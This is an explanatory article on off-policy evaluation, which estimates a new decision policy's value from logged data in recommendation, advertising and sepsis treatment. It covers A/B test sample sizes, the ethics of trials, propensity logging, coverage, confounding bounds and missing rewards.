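# Estimating a policy's value from logged data before deployment: offline evaluation in recommendation, advertising and medical treatment

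## Why live tests can be costly or dangerous, and what logged data offer instead

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a new decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. For example, an online shop stores which product it recommended to each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, and a hospital stores which drugs and fluids each patient received and whether the patient survived. The most trustworthy way to evaluate a new rule is to try it on live users or patients and count what happens, but this takes time and money, and in medicine patients can die. With OPE, analysts first get what evidence they can from the old records, so that they can stop a bad rule before it reaches anyone.

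### Policies, actions and rewards

A *policy* is a rule for making decisions. It takes the *context*, which is what the system or doctor knows about the case when choosing, and picks an *action*. The choice may be partly random, so a policy is formally described by a set of probabilities, where $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in context $x$. The *reward* is the number later recorded as the outcome. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn if it made all the decisions. The *logging policy* (often called the behaviour policy in medical papers) made the recorded decisions, and the *target policy* is the new one whose value we want to estimate.

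The table below gives examples of each term from three settings. The treatment column concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is the main example in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019).

| Term | Recommendation | Advertising | Treatment of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The visitor's age and past purchases | The web page and the user's browsing history | Vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses |
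| Action | Which fashion item to show | Which ad to put in a free slot | How much intravenous fluid to give now |
| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 for none | Revenue from the display | 1 if the patient survives the hospital stay, 0 if not |
| Policy | Show the item with the highest predicted click rate | Show the ad with the highest predicted revenue | Give fluid when blood pressure falls below a set level |
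| Value | Click rate over all visitors | Average revenue per display | Survival rate |
| Logging policy | The recommender in use last month | The ad selector now in production | The doctors' own practice |
| Target policy | A retrained recommender | A selector with a new revenue model | A dosing rule that an algorithm learned from past cases |

In symbols, the value is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a),$$

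where $p(x)$ is how common context $x$ is and $q(x,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in that context. Only the middle factor belongs to the policy. If a shop swaps its recommender, the same people come with the same tastes, at least to a first approximation, and only the choices change. *Uplift* is the new policy's value minus the current policy's value.

A policy's value is only as meaningful as the reward people choose. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for meeting a blood-pressure target may learn to give too much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and do lasting harm while its score improves.

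### How an A/B test estimates uplift

The standard live experiment on a website is the *A/B test*. The platform assigns each user at random to the current policy (arm A) or the new one (arm B) and keeps the user there on later visits. At the end, analysts estimate the uplift by subtracting the average reward in arm A from the average reward in arm B. Both arms run over the same days with fixed shares of the traffic, so a holiday or an outage affects both alike.

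The random assignment matters more than the subtraction. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) illustrates why with a case from Microsoft Office 365. Users who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more of these problems and also have more reason to stay. Without random assignment, a third factor like this can distort any comparison between groups, even if nobody thought to measure it. A coin flip is unrelated to how heavily a person uses the product or to anything else about them, so two large groups formed by coin flips differ systematically only in the policy they receive.

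Companies that run many such tests have learned to distrust their own judgement. Only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's platform improved the metric they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi and Longbotham. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports lower success rates of 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. These figures are rough because the companies count success in different ways. Even so, most of what a company tests is no better than what it already has, and users in arm B still receive it during the test.

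### Sixteen million impressions per arm

Changes to a mature system tend to have small effects, which take very large samples to detect. Suppose 1% of impressions (single showings of an item or ad) lead to a click, and a team wants to detect a rise to 1.01%, a relative change of 1%. Each impression counts as 1 if it leads to a click and 0 otherwise, with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01\times 0.99 = 0.0099$. With $n$ impressions in each arm of the test, the difference between the two click rates has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

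At the usual 5% significance level, analysts count a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of clearing that bar when the effect exists. For that, the true difference $\delta$ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the bar, or 2.8 in all. Setting $\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives $15.68\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, which Kohavi and colleagues round up to a rule of thumb:

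$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16\times 0.0099}{(0.0001)^2} = 15.84 \text{ million}.$$

So each arm needs about 16 million impressions, and the whole test needs about 32 million. A site that can devote a million impressions a day to the test would need about a month to finish it.

Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times the data. Detecting a given relative uplift also takes more data when clicks are rarer. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo put the typical click rate of a display ad near 0.1%, and they usually looked for an uplift of 1%. By the same formula, that takes about 160 million impressions per arm. Large effects need far less data. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, by Saito, Aihara and colleagues, reports a week-long test on the Japanese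 fashion site ZOZOTOWN in which items picked at random drew clicks 0.35% of the time and items picked by a learning algorithm 0.50%. About 30,000 impressions per arm would be enough to detect that difference. But the baseline there was random choice, and most production systems are harder to beat.

The formula also assumes that impressions are independent. Platforms usually randomise users, and one user's visits resemble each other, so a hundred visits from ten people carry less information than a hundred visits from a hundred people. The figure of sixteen million is therefore best read as a minimum. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) presents a correction worked out at Apple. One test there needed four weeks on 10% of daily traffic, rather than the one week calculated with the standard formula.

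### What a live test costs a company

Much of the work in a live test comes before any user sees the change. A prototype that runs on a researcher's machine can't serve live traffic, and Gilotte and colleagues list the work of bringing it up to production standard among the reasons companies are slow to try new ideas. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running the test for at least one full week, to cover both weekdays and the weekend, and longer if users may be reacting to a change's novelty rather than its merit.

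Traffic for live tests is scarce even at very large companies. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the mobile app's home screen alone, and that the company still struggles to test all its ideas. Marketplaces face tighter limits. If the two arms of a test share sellers or listings, a policy in one arm can use up what the other would have sold, so some platforms split both sides of the market into isolated groups. According to *The Price of Isolation* (2026), such tests occupy so much of both populations that, at strict tolerances, a team can run only one or two at a time.

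Live tests can also harm the people in them. In the two parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of experiments show an improvement, and results across the company lean negative because any bug can make a polished product worse. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that Spotify withdrew the changes in 42% of experiments after its monitoring metrics had worsened. The post advertises Spotify's own testing product, and one passage also counts changes that merely failed to help, so 42% is probably too high as a measure of harm. Even so, many listeners spent part of the year with a version that Spotify later judged not worth keeping.

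Live tests in advertising put advertisers' money at risk. *HOBA* (2026), a paper on an automated bidding system, describes a cautious first phase on 5% of a platform's advertisements, which still covered 1,247 campaigns with $2.1 million in budgets. The system did well, but a faulty one would have spent those budgets badly. Starting small and expanding later, as Kohavi and Longbotham also recommend, limits the damage from gross errors. However, small effects take longer to detect with less traffic, and using more traffic to detect them sooner exposes more users to the new system.

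### Experiments on patients

The randomised controlled trial is medicine's older form of the A/B test. The two use much the same statistics but raise different ethical concerns. A dull recommendation wastes a few seconds of a shopper's time, but a patient with sepsis who gets too little or too much fluid may die or lose the use of an organ, and withdrawing the policy when monitoring metrics worsen cannot undo that harm.

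For this reason researchers must normally obtain informed consent by explaining the purpose, the risks and the alternatives, and the patient may refuse or leave the trial. The textbook survey *Recommender Systems* (2023) likens website users in an A/B test to subjects in a drug trial, since neither group knows which version it is getting. But unlike trial patients, who have agreed to this, website users have usually accepted only the terms of service. Consent is harder to obtain in sepsis, because the patient may be confused or unconscious and treatment can't wait. Trials in emergency care then depend on consent from relatives, or on special legal provisions for research without prior consent.

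Consent alone doesn't justify a randomised trial. A doctor owes each patient the best care available, and so may assign treatments at random only while there is real uncertainty about which is better. Research ethicists call this uncertainty *equipoise*, and they usually look for it among experts as a group, since an individual doctor may well prefer one treatment. Researchers therefore may not assign patients to a policy that the evidence already marks as worse, or withhold one that it has already shown to be better. Independent committees watch the interim results of large trials and can stop a trial once it is clear which treatment is better.

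Gottesman and colleagues note that clinicians still vary widely in how they manage sepsis, which suggests real uncertainty about many of the decisions. That uncertainty need not extend to whatever an algorithm proposes. A learned policy may recommend a dose that hardly any doctor would give that patient, and someone must then produce evidence that the dose is reasonable before a trial can begin. Trials are also few and slow, while a learning algorithm can produce hundreds of candidate policies in an afternoon. Past records are the obvious place to look for reasons to discard most of these policies.

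### Why accuracy does not answer the question

OPE estimates what the average outcome would have been if the target policy had made the decisions. This is difficult because each record holds an outcome only for the action the logging policy took. As Saito and colleagues point out, a news site's log records whether a user read the displayed article, but not whether they would have read the others the site could have shown. The log also holds far more examples of the actions the logging policy favoured.

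A common substitute for live tests in recommendation research is to hide some of the recorded clicks and score each candidate system on how well it predicts them. This can rank systems in the wrong order, because the number of clicks on a product depends on how often it was shown as well as on how much people like it. Suppose a shop randomly shows product A to 9,000 visitors and product B to 1,000. If 2% of those who see A click, and 4% of those who see B, A gets 180 clicks and B gets 40. A policy of always showing A then predicts 180 of the 220 clicks correctly, or 82%, while always showing B predicts only 18%. Yet the value of always showing B, measured as the share of visitors who click, is 4%, twice that of always showing A.

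In logs from real catalogues, a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it, as Jeunen (2019) observes in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*. Many common test procedures also let a model use later behaviour to "predict" earlier behaviour. Jeunen cites several studies in which rankings from held-out data contradicted live A/B tests, and *Recommender Systems* describes the correlation between offline and online results as often weak or missing.

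In medicine, the corresponding shortcut is to score a policy by how often it agrees with doctors. A policy that always copies the doctors gets a perfect score but has zero uplift. Two policies that each differ from the doctors in ten cases out of a hundred both score 90%, even if one omits a useless drug in those cases and the other omits a life-saving one. The records don't show what would have happened to those twenty patients without the drugs.

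An analyst also cannot simply compare the patients who happened to get the proposed treatment with those who did not. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who may receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse because they were sicker to begin with. A naive comparison would count early fluids as harmful, which is the same mistake as in the Office 365 example but with more serious consequences.

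In its simplest form, OPE finds the records where the logging policy took the action the target policy would have taken, and gives them extra weight to make up for their rarity. In the invented shop, the 1,000 visitors who saw B yield an estimate of 4% for "always B", although the shop has never run that policy. The estimate is sound because the shop sometimes showed B (a condition called coverage) and chose who saw it at random, so there was no confounding.

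### Where the methods came from

This weighting is older than any recommender system. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator for survey sampling that weights each respondent by the inverse of their probability of selection. If a survey interviews one in ten rural households and one in a hundred urban ones, each rural answer counts ten times and each urban answer a hundred times, and the estimated totals are correct on average. By 1949, researchers simulating how particles pass through matter had developed a closely related idea. Few simulated particles get through a thick shield, so the researchers sampled those rare paths more often than they would naturally occur and gave each a smaller weight in the sum. The technique became known as *importance sampling*.

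Biostatisticians arrived at the same weights while working on missing data. When some patients in a study lack a measurement, researchers can give more weight to similar patients who have it, and James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao set out a general method of this sort in 1994. The outcome a patient would have had under another treatment is also missing data. In 2000 Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh brought importance sampling to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with sequences of decisions. Medical researchers applied reinforcement learning to epilepsy, HIV and then sepsis, and needed a way to judge the resulting policies without trying them on anyone.

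Web companies had an advantage over hospitals because they could randomise their choices and record the probabilities. Yahoo published logs from a part of its news page that had shown articles chosen uniformly at random, and other researchers used them to test their own policies. At Criteo, Gilotte and colleagues used the term "offline A/B test" for comparing two systems using logs from only one, and they checked their estimates against real A/B tests. Saito and colleagues released logs from ZOZOTOWN, which had run two policies side by side, so anyone could estimate one policy's value from the other's data and compare the estimate with the first policy's actual results.

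More recent work uses OPE to improve live tests. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) notes that an updated policy often picks the same action as the old one. The outcomes in those cases add noise to an A/B test but no information about the difference between the policies, and off-policy weights can reduce their influence. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses the same overlap to compare similar policies more precisely. Both papers still call the live experiment the gold standard. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a study of reserve prices (the lowest prices at which an advertising auction will sell a slot), in effect does the same. Its best policy scored well offline, but the study recommended logging what that policy would have chosen while the old one stayed in use, and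 then running a controlled live test.

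## What the logs must record

Off-policy evaluation can use only what the logging system stored when it made each decision. Analysts can replace a poor formula years later, but they can't recover the other items a recommender might have shown if the system didn't log them. Each record should hold six pieces of information.

| Field | Example from a shop | Why the evaluation needs it |
|---|---|---|
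| Context, as the logging policy saw it | Age band and last ten purchases at that moment | The target policy must choose from the same information |
| Actions available | The 40 items in stock | Each policy's probabilities must add up to one over these items |
| Action taken | Item 17 | The reward belongs to this action only |
| Propensity (the logging policy's probability of taking that action) | 0.05 | It determines how much weight the record gets |
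| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 for none, blank if unknown | A blank stored as 0 turns a lost outcome into a failure |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:31 | It ties the reward to the decision and to the version of the policy then running |

The logs must record the information available when each decision was made, which is easy to get wrong. If engineers rebuild a visitor's profile from today's database, the profile may include the purchase that the recommendation led to, and a target policy that uses the profile will seem to predict that purchase. Hospital records have a similar weakness because a nurse may enter a drug hours after giving it.

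### Coverage

*Coverage* means that in every context $x$, the logging policy $\pi_0$ has some chance of taking each action $a$ that the target policy $\pi$ might take. Formally, $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$.

In the invented shop, the click rate is 2% for product A and 4% for product B. A target policy would show A to 70% of visitors, B to 20%, and C, which the shop has never shown, to the other 10%. A and B contribute 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.2 percentage points to the policy's value. C could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the value lies between 2.2% and 12.2%, and more records from the same logging policy won't narrow that range. Simple reweighting gives 2.2%, which is right only if nobody would click on C.

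A deterministic logging policy, such as one that always shows the item with the highest score, gives one action in each context a propensity of 1 and all the others 0. The logs then contain evidence about a new policy only where it chooses the same action as the old one, while any improvement comes entirely from the cases where the two differ. A model can estimate the missing rewards from similar users or items, but those estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The same problem arises in medicine wherever all doctors follow the same guideline.

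*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) calls the condition above weak overlap. Under strong overlap, the logging policy takes every available action at least occasionally, so analysts can evaluate any policy proposed later, but the system must also show items that no sensible policy would choose.

### The price of exploration

The simplest way to get coverage is an *epsilon-greedy* policy, which usually shows its top-ranked item but picks at random from the whole catalogue in a small share ε of cases. On ZOZOTOWN, the click rate was 0.35% for random items and 0.50% for the algorithm's choices. At those rates, randomising 5% of impressions would lower the overall rate to 0.4925%, a loss of 1.5% of clicks, which is more than the 1% uplift Criteo's researchers usually hoped to detect.

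Suppose a logging policy picks at random from a catalogue of 1,000 items 5% of the time and otherwise shows its favourite. Each other item then has a propensity, or probability of being shown, of only 0.00005, so the logs contain little evidence about any one of them. To estimate a target policy's value, analysts multiply each reward by an *importance weight* and average the results. The weight is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the propensity. If the target policy always picks one of the rare items, the weight for that item is 20,000, and a few clicks can greatly change the estimate.

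Douglas and colleagues ask which propensities would make this weighted average most accurate for a given amount of traffic. Uniform randomisation protects best against the worst case if the designers know nothing about either the rewards or the future target policy, but platforms nearly always know more than that. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the target policy spread its choices over the ten best. When the logging policy chose among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards, 1,000 records gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from uniform logging.

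When the designers know both the target policy and the average reward $q(x,a)$ of each action, and rewards are 0 or 1, the best logging policy is

$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{q(x,a)}.$$

Suppose a streaming service has two programmes, and users who see them play the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A badly designed target policy shows the first to 10% of users and the second to 90%, so its value is 0.18. The formula gives the first programme 0.1 × √0.9 ≈ 0.095 and the second 0.9 × √0.1 ≈ 0.285, so the logging policy shows the first to 25% of users. This logging policy has a value of 0.30 while it collects data, and it needs about a quarter fewer records than a live run of the target policy for the same precision. A record without a reward adds zero to the sum whatever its weight, so most of the noise comes from rewarded records. Showing popular items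 more often keeps the weights on those records small.

The formula requires the average rewards, which are partly what the logging is meant to discover. In simulations by Douglas and colleagues, noisy reward predictions sometimes made estimates from the designed policy less accurate than estimates from running the target policy. Pulling each prediction towards the average for its context recovered much of the lost accuracy. If a team expects to evaluate several target policies, it should replace $\pi(a\mid x)$ with the root mean square of their probabilities. With two candidates, an item that one shows 80% of the time and the other never shows then counts as 57% rather than the ordinary average of 40%, so each candidate's distinctive choices get enough data. For a deterministic target policy, the best logging policy is the target policy itself, so the design offers no improvement.

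Many platforms can't set a separate probability for every user and item, but they can use a cruder rule and choose evenly among the *k* items with the highest predicted rewards. For a target policy spread over 200 of 100,000 items, the best *k* was 181 with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000. With 1,000 records, the rule's mean squared error at the best *k* was about a fiftieth of that of the best softmax policy, which gives every item some chance, rising steeply with predicted reward. But the rule never logs items outside the *k*, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data. Douglas and colleagues offer a rule for when to include an item. If the data will contain about $m$ visits in a context and the item's average reward there is $q$, logging it with a probability above $1/(q(m+1))$ is sure to lower the total error. With 1,000 visits and an average reward of 5%, this threshold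 is 2%.

A team with one known target policy has good reason to log narrowly, but a team that doesn't know what it will want to test next year should randomise more widely. It can limit the loss by keeping the logging policy's value above a fixed share of the current policy's, as in work by Wan and others.

### Recorded and estimated propensities

Platforms that randomise their choices can record exact propensities, but many don't. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that calculating propensities for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and that many algorithms draw an item without computing its probability. For recommenders that work in two stages, *CASP* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the two stages. If the first stage selects a group of candidates with probability 0.2 and the second picks an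 item from that group with probability 0.1, the combined propensity is 0.02. Storing only the 0.1 would make the weight five times too small.

Athey and colleagues propose a smaller record. With each item shown, the platform stores one item it could have shown instead and the ratio of the two items' probabilities of being shown. From many such pairs, analysts can estimate how a feature of the content affects users, such as whether a listing does better when the host smiles in the photograph. This works even if the logs omit user characteristics that influenced which item was shown. Unlike OPE, the method can't estimate the value of an arbitrary new policy.

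A team that didn't log propensities has to estimate them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did so for a 23-session pilot of a chatbot that chose both a tool and a conversational style at each turn. The researchers predicted the tool with one model and the style with another, then multiplied the two probabilities, which assumes that the choices are independent given the context. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average for the tool and 5 for the style. A line of code to record the probabilities at each decision would have avoided the problem.

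Hospitals can't record the probability of each treatment, because doctors don't choose treatments by drawing random numbers. Analysts instead fit a model that predicts the treatment from the patient's record, and use its probabilities as propensities. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does this for 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It raises very small probabilities to 0.0001 to avoid dividing by numbers even closer to zero when computing weights. This keeps the arithmetic stable but provides no evidence about doses that no doctor gave.

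### What errors in propensities do

Because the propensity is the denominator of the weight, the same error changes the weight far more when the propensity is small. An estimate of 0.49 for a true 0.50 changes the weight by 2%, while an estimate of 0.01 for a true 0.02 doubles it. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* points out that errors that average to zero still cause bias. Suppose the true propensity is 0.10 and the model gives 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. The correct inverse is 10, but the two estimated inverses, 20 and 6.7, average 13.3.

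The model therefore needs to be *calibrated*, meaning that when it assigns 20% to a treatment, doctors give it in about 20% of such cases. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) first measured how propensity errors affect the estimated value in a simple 15-step navigation task. An average error of only 0.06 could put the estimate off by more than 50%. They then compared models of doctors' choices in sepsis, scoring each by the gap between its predicted probabilities and the treatments that similar patients in a held-out set had received. On a scale from 0 to 1, a neural network's gap grew from 0.21 for the least ill patients to 0.43 for the most ill. A simple method that averages over the most similar past patients had smaller gaps of 0.13 and 0.20.

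That comparison favours the simple method, because the reference values were also averages over similar patients. But importance weighting also gave more accurate value estimates with the simple method, with a mean squared error of 2.48 against 4.04 in one test and 2.04 against 4.65 in another. A model's errors are most serious for the sickest patients, because there are few such patients and their treatment matters most.

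Estimated propensities can work better than the true ones. Suppose a shop shows A or B by coin flip, and by chance 60 of 100 visitors see A. Six of them click, so A's observed click rate is 10%. With the true propensity of 0.5, each click counts double, and the estimate for "always A" is 12%. With the observed share of 0.6, the estimate is (6/0.6)/100, or 10%. The estimated propensity corrects for the extra visitors who happened to see A.

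*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimating the logging policy's probabilities from the logs, instead of using the true ones, lowers the variance in large samples. Estimating them from more of the recorded context than the logging policy used can lower it further, but adds bias in small samples. The result assumes that the fitted family of models contains the true logging policy. A platform can satisfy that assumption by fitting a model to choices it randomised itself, but nobody can guarantee that it holds for the decisions of a hospital's doctors.

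### Confounding

Even a perfectly calibrated model can give misleading estimates if the logs omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Analysts call this *confounding*. Suppose a hospital treated 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill.

| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
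| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both severity groups, but if the records omit severity, only the last row is visible and the drug seems to raise mortality. Like early fluids in sepsis, it looks harmful because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. With severity recorded, the estimated mortality is 22.5% if doctors treat everyone (the average of 40% and 5%) and 30% if they treat no one (the average of 50% and 10%).

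The propensity, or chance of getting the drug, was 0.8 for a severe case and 0.2 for a mild one. Without severity data, an analyst would estimate it as 0.5 for everyone. If each record had included the true propensity, the analyst could have recovered the 22.5% without knowing who was severely ill, by calculating 320/0.8 + 10/0.2 = 450 deaths among 2,000 patients. The best argument for storing exact propensities is that they contain the information about the choice needed to compute the weights, even when the stored context is incomplete.

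Doctors supply no such numbers, and intensive-care records are probably confounded. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that doctors treating sepsis probably used information that never reached the database. Confounding can cause large errors. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which one large observational study associated with a 40–50% reduction in coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, the researchers stopped the hormone arm early because of a dangerous increase in heart disease. In advertising, a randomised trial at eBay showed that search ads had looked effective largely because earlier analyses ignored users' existing intentions and loyalty.

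### How strong a hidden factor must be

No test on the records alone can rule out confounding. Analysts can instead work out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. Kallus and Zhou limit its strength with a number Γ (gamma). Let $e$ be the propensity given the recorded context, and $e^*$ the true propensity, which also reflects the hidden factor. The limit is

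$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{e^*/(1-e^*)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

Suppose an unrecorded factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma=1$ means no confounding. If $e$ is the probability of treatment estimated from the records and $W=1/e$ is the corresponding weight, the true weight must lie between $1+(W-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(W-1)$. Analysts then calculate the highest and lowest estimates of a policy's value that weights within these limits allow.

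In the drug example without severity, $e$ is 0.5 and $W$ is 2, so each true weight lies between $1+1/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma$, and the upper limit is Γ times the lower. The drug looks safest when the 330 treated patients who died get the smallest weight and the 670 who survived get the largest. Mortality if everyone is treated is then $330/(330+670\,\Gamma)$. If the 180 untreated patients who died get the largest weight and the 820 who survived get the smallest, mortality if no one is treated is $180\,\Gamma/(180\,\Gamma+820)$. Both are about 25% at Γ = 1.5, so a hidden factor slightly stronger than 1.5 could reverse the apparent ranking.

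This calculation is a little too pessimistic because it allows weights that couldn't all be true at once. True weights must average exactly 2 in each group here, and imposing that constraint raises the tipping point to about 1.8. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct formula for the tightest bounds possible without new assumptions. The formula works for any number of treatments and avoids the earlier method's unstable search over weights.

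Whether 1.8 is reassuring depends on what doctors know. Severity moves the odds of treatment from 1:1 to 4:1 for severe cases and 1:4 for mild ones, so its Γ is 4. Anyone who knows that doctors mostly gave this drug to the sickest patients should reject the naive conclusion. But at Γ = 4, even the tighter bounds put mortality between 21% and 58% if everyone gets the drug, and between 11% and 45% if no one does. Each interval contains the true rate, but the two overlap too much to show which policy is better.

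The data can't determine the right value of Γ. One way to choose it is to remove a recorded variable, such as age, see how much the odds of treatment change, and ask whether a hidden variable could plausibly matter as much. Without some limit on the influence of hidden variables, the bounds are typically useless, according to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022). Kallus and Zhou also use the bounds to look for the policy whose worst-case result compares best with current care. If no policy can be shown to improve on current care under the assumed Γ, their method can leave care unchanged.

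The bounds tend to widen when treatment involves many decisions, since a hidden factor can affect each one. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) limits this widening by assuming that confounding affects only one decision. In a sepsis simulation with a true Γ of 5, its bounds could distinguish a policy with antibiotics from one without them up to Γ = 5.6, while a naive approach could no longer do so at 1.75. The gain depends on that assumption, which clinicians would have to justify for each disease. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) extends the bounds to decisions that continue indefinitely, for hidden factors that follow a stable pattern.

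### Confounding in recommender logs

Confounding can occur in a recommender's logs when analysts ignore some of the data that determined its choices, even though the platform holds all of those data. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) examines the common shortcut of estimating an item's propensity from how often the system showed it across all users.

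Their example has a niche item that one group of users always likes and everyone else ignores, and a popular item that 70% of each group likes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users are fans of the niche item, and the logging policy picks the better item for each user 95% of the time. It shows the niche item to 380 fans and 30 other people, so 380 of the 410 who see it like it. An estimate that uses the same propensity for every user puts the value of always showing the niche item at 93%. The true value is 40%, below the popular item's 70%, so the platform would choose the wrong policy.

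Standard checks don't catch this. One compares the stored propensities with how often the system took each action, but they match here because the analyst calculated the propensities from those frequencies. Another checks that the importance weights average 1, and Jeunen and London prove that they still do.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows, with simulations at Criteo, that ordinary engineering can create the same problem. A team adds a user feature to its click model, deploys the new recommender, and then drops the feature to save engineering costs. The next model learns from logs in which the dropped feature influenced what people saw, so it misjudges the items and the click rate falls. The effect disappears once the simpler policy has produced a day of new logs.

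If only arm B of an A/B test uses a feature but both arms train on their combined logs, the feature confounds arm A's training data. This worsens arm A's performance for as long as the test runs and makes B look better than it is. Training each arm on its own logs prevents this but leaves each with less data. Separate models of clicks and sales can confound each other in the same way if each ignores a feature that the other uses.

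### What a released dataset must keep

Companies and hospitals usually simplify their records before sharing them. Yahoo reduced 1,193 user features to six for its news page recommender and published only those six. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives the exact condition under which such a reduction is harmless. A release may merge two cases into one kind of record only if both have the same importance weight for every action that matters. If it merges cases with different weights, no amount of extra data can recover the distinction.

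In the drug example, the weight of a treated patient under the policy "treat everyone" is 1.25 in a severe case and 5 in a mild one, so nobody can evaluate that policy from a release that omits severity. If the hospital had assigned the drug by coin flip, both weights would be 2 and the release could omit severity. Evaluating the policy "treat only severe cases" would still require it, because otherwise nobody could tell which patients the policy would treat. Whether a dataset is adequate therefore depends on which policies people want to evaluate with it. It can even be adequate for comparing two policies when it is inadequate for estimating the value of either, if the policies differ only in cases that the release distinguishes.

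A publisher can repair a release without restoring all the detail. Lee and colleagues add a label that splits each kind of record into a limited number of categories with similar weights. In 24 tasks built from KuaiRec, a dataset of video recommendations, labels with up to 64 categories narrowed the range of possible answers by a median of 93%. The publisher must decide in advance which policies the labels should support.

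### Rewards that go missing

Logs sometimes record an action but not its outcome. Standard methods can still give sound estimates if recorded facts explain why the outcome is missing, as when patients drop out of a study because of side effects that the doctors wrote down. The methods fail when the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using film ratings. Suppose 80 of 100 viewers enjoy a comedy and 40 of 100 enjoy a horror film, but only those who enjoy a film rate it. Both films get top marks, and a policy that recommends them at random looks as good as any other. In sepsis data, patients who die leave shorter records and tend to have had worse organ-failure scores, so the later records come disproportionately from healthier patients. Analysts can't tell from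 the observed data alone whether the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, so they need to know how the records were produced.

Wang and colleagues correct for such gaps by giving more weight to records of the kind that often go missing. Estimating how often these records go missing requires another variable that carries information about the missing outcomes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses data recorded afterwards. For example, a patient who feels worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the hospital still records the next laboratory results. The method estimates from complete records how later results relate to questionnaire scores, then uses that relationship to fill in the missing scores.

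This works only if the later results carry enough information about the score and are otherwise unrelated to whether the patient answered. Every level of reward must also have some chance of being recorded. Advertising data may not meet that last condition. A customer may click an ad on a phone and later make a large purchase on a computer without the platform being able to connect the two, so the most valuable sales are the most likely to go unrecorded. If the platform never links such sales to their ads, it has no complete examples to learn their value from.

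## Estimating the value of single decisions

Off-policy estimates are easiest to understand when each record holds one decision. A visitor arrives, the system shows one item, one reward follows, and the choice doesn't affect later visitors. Researchers call this setting a *contextual bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The estimators for ranked lists and courses of treatment build on this setting.

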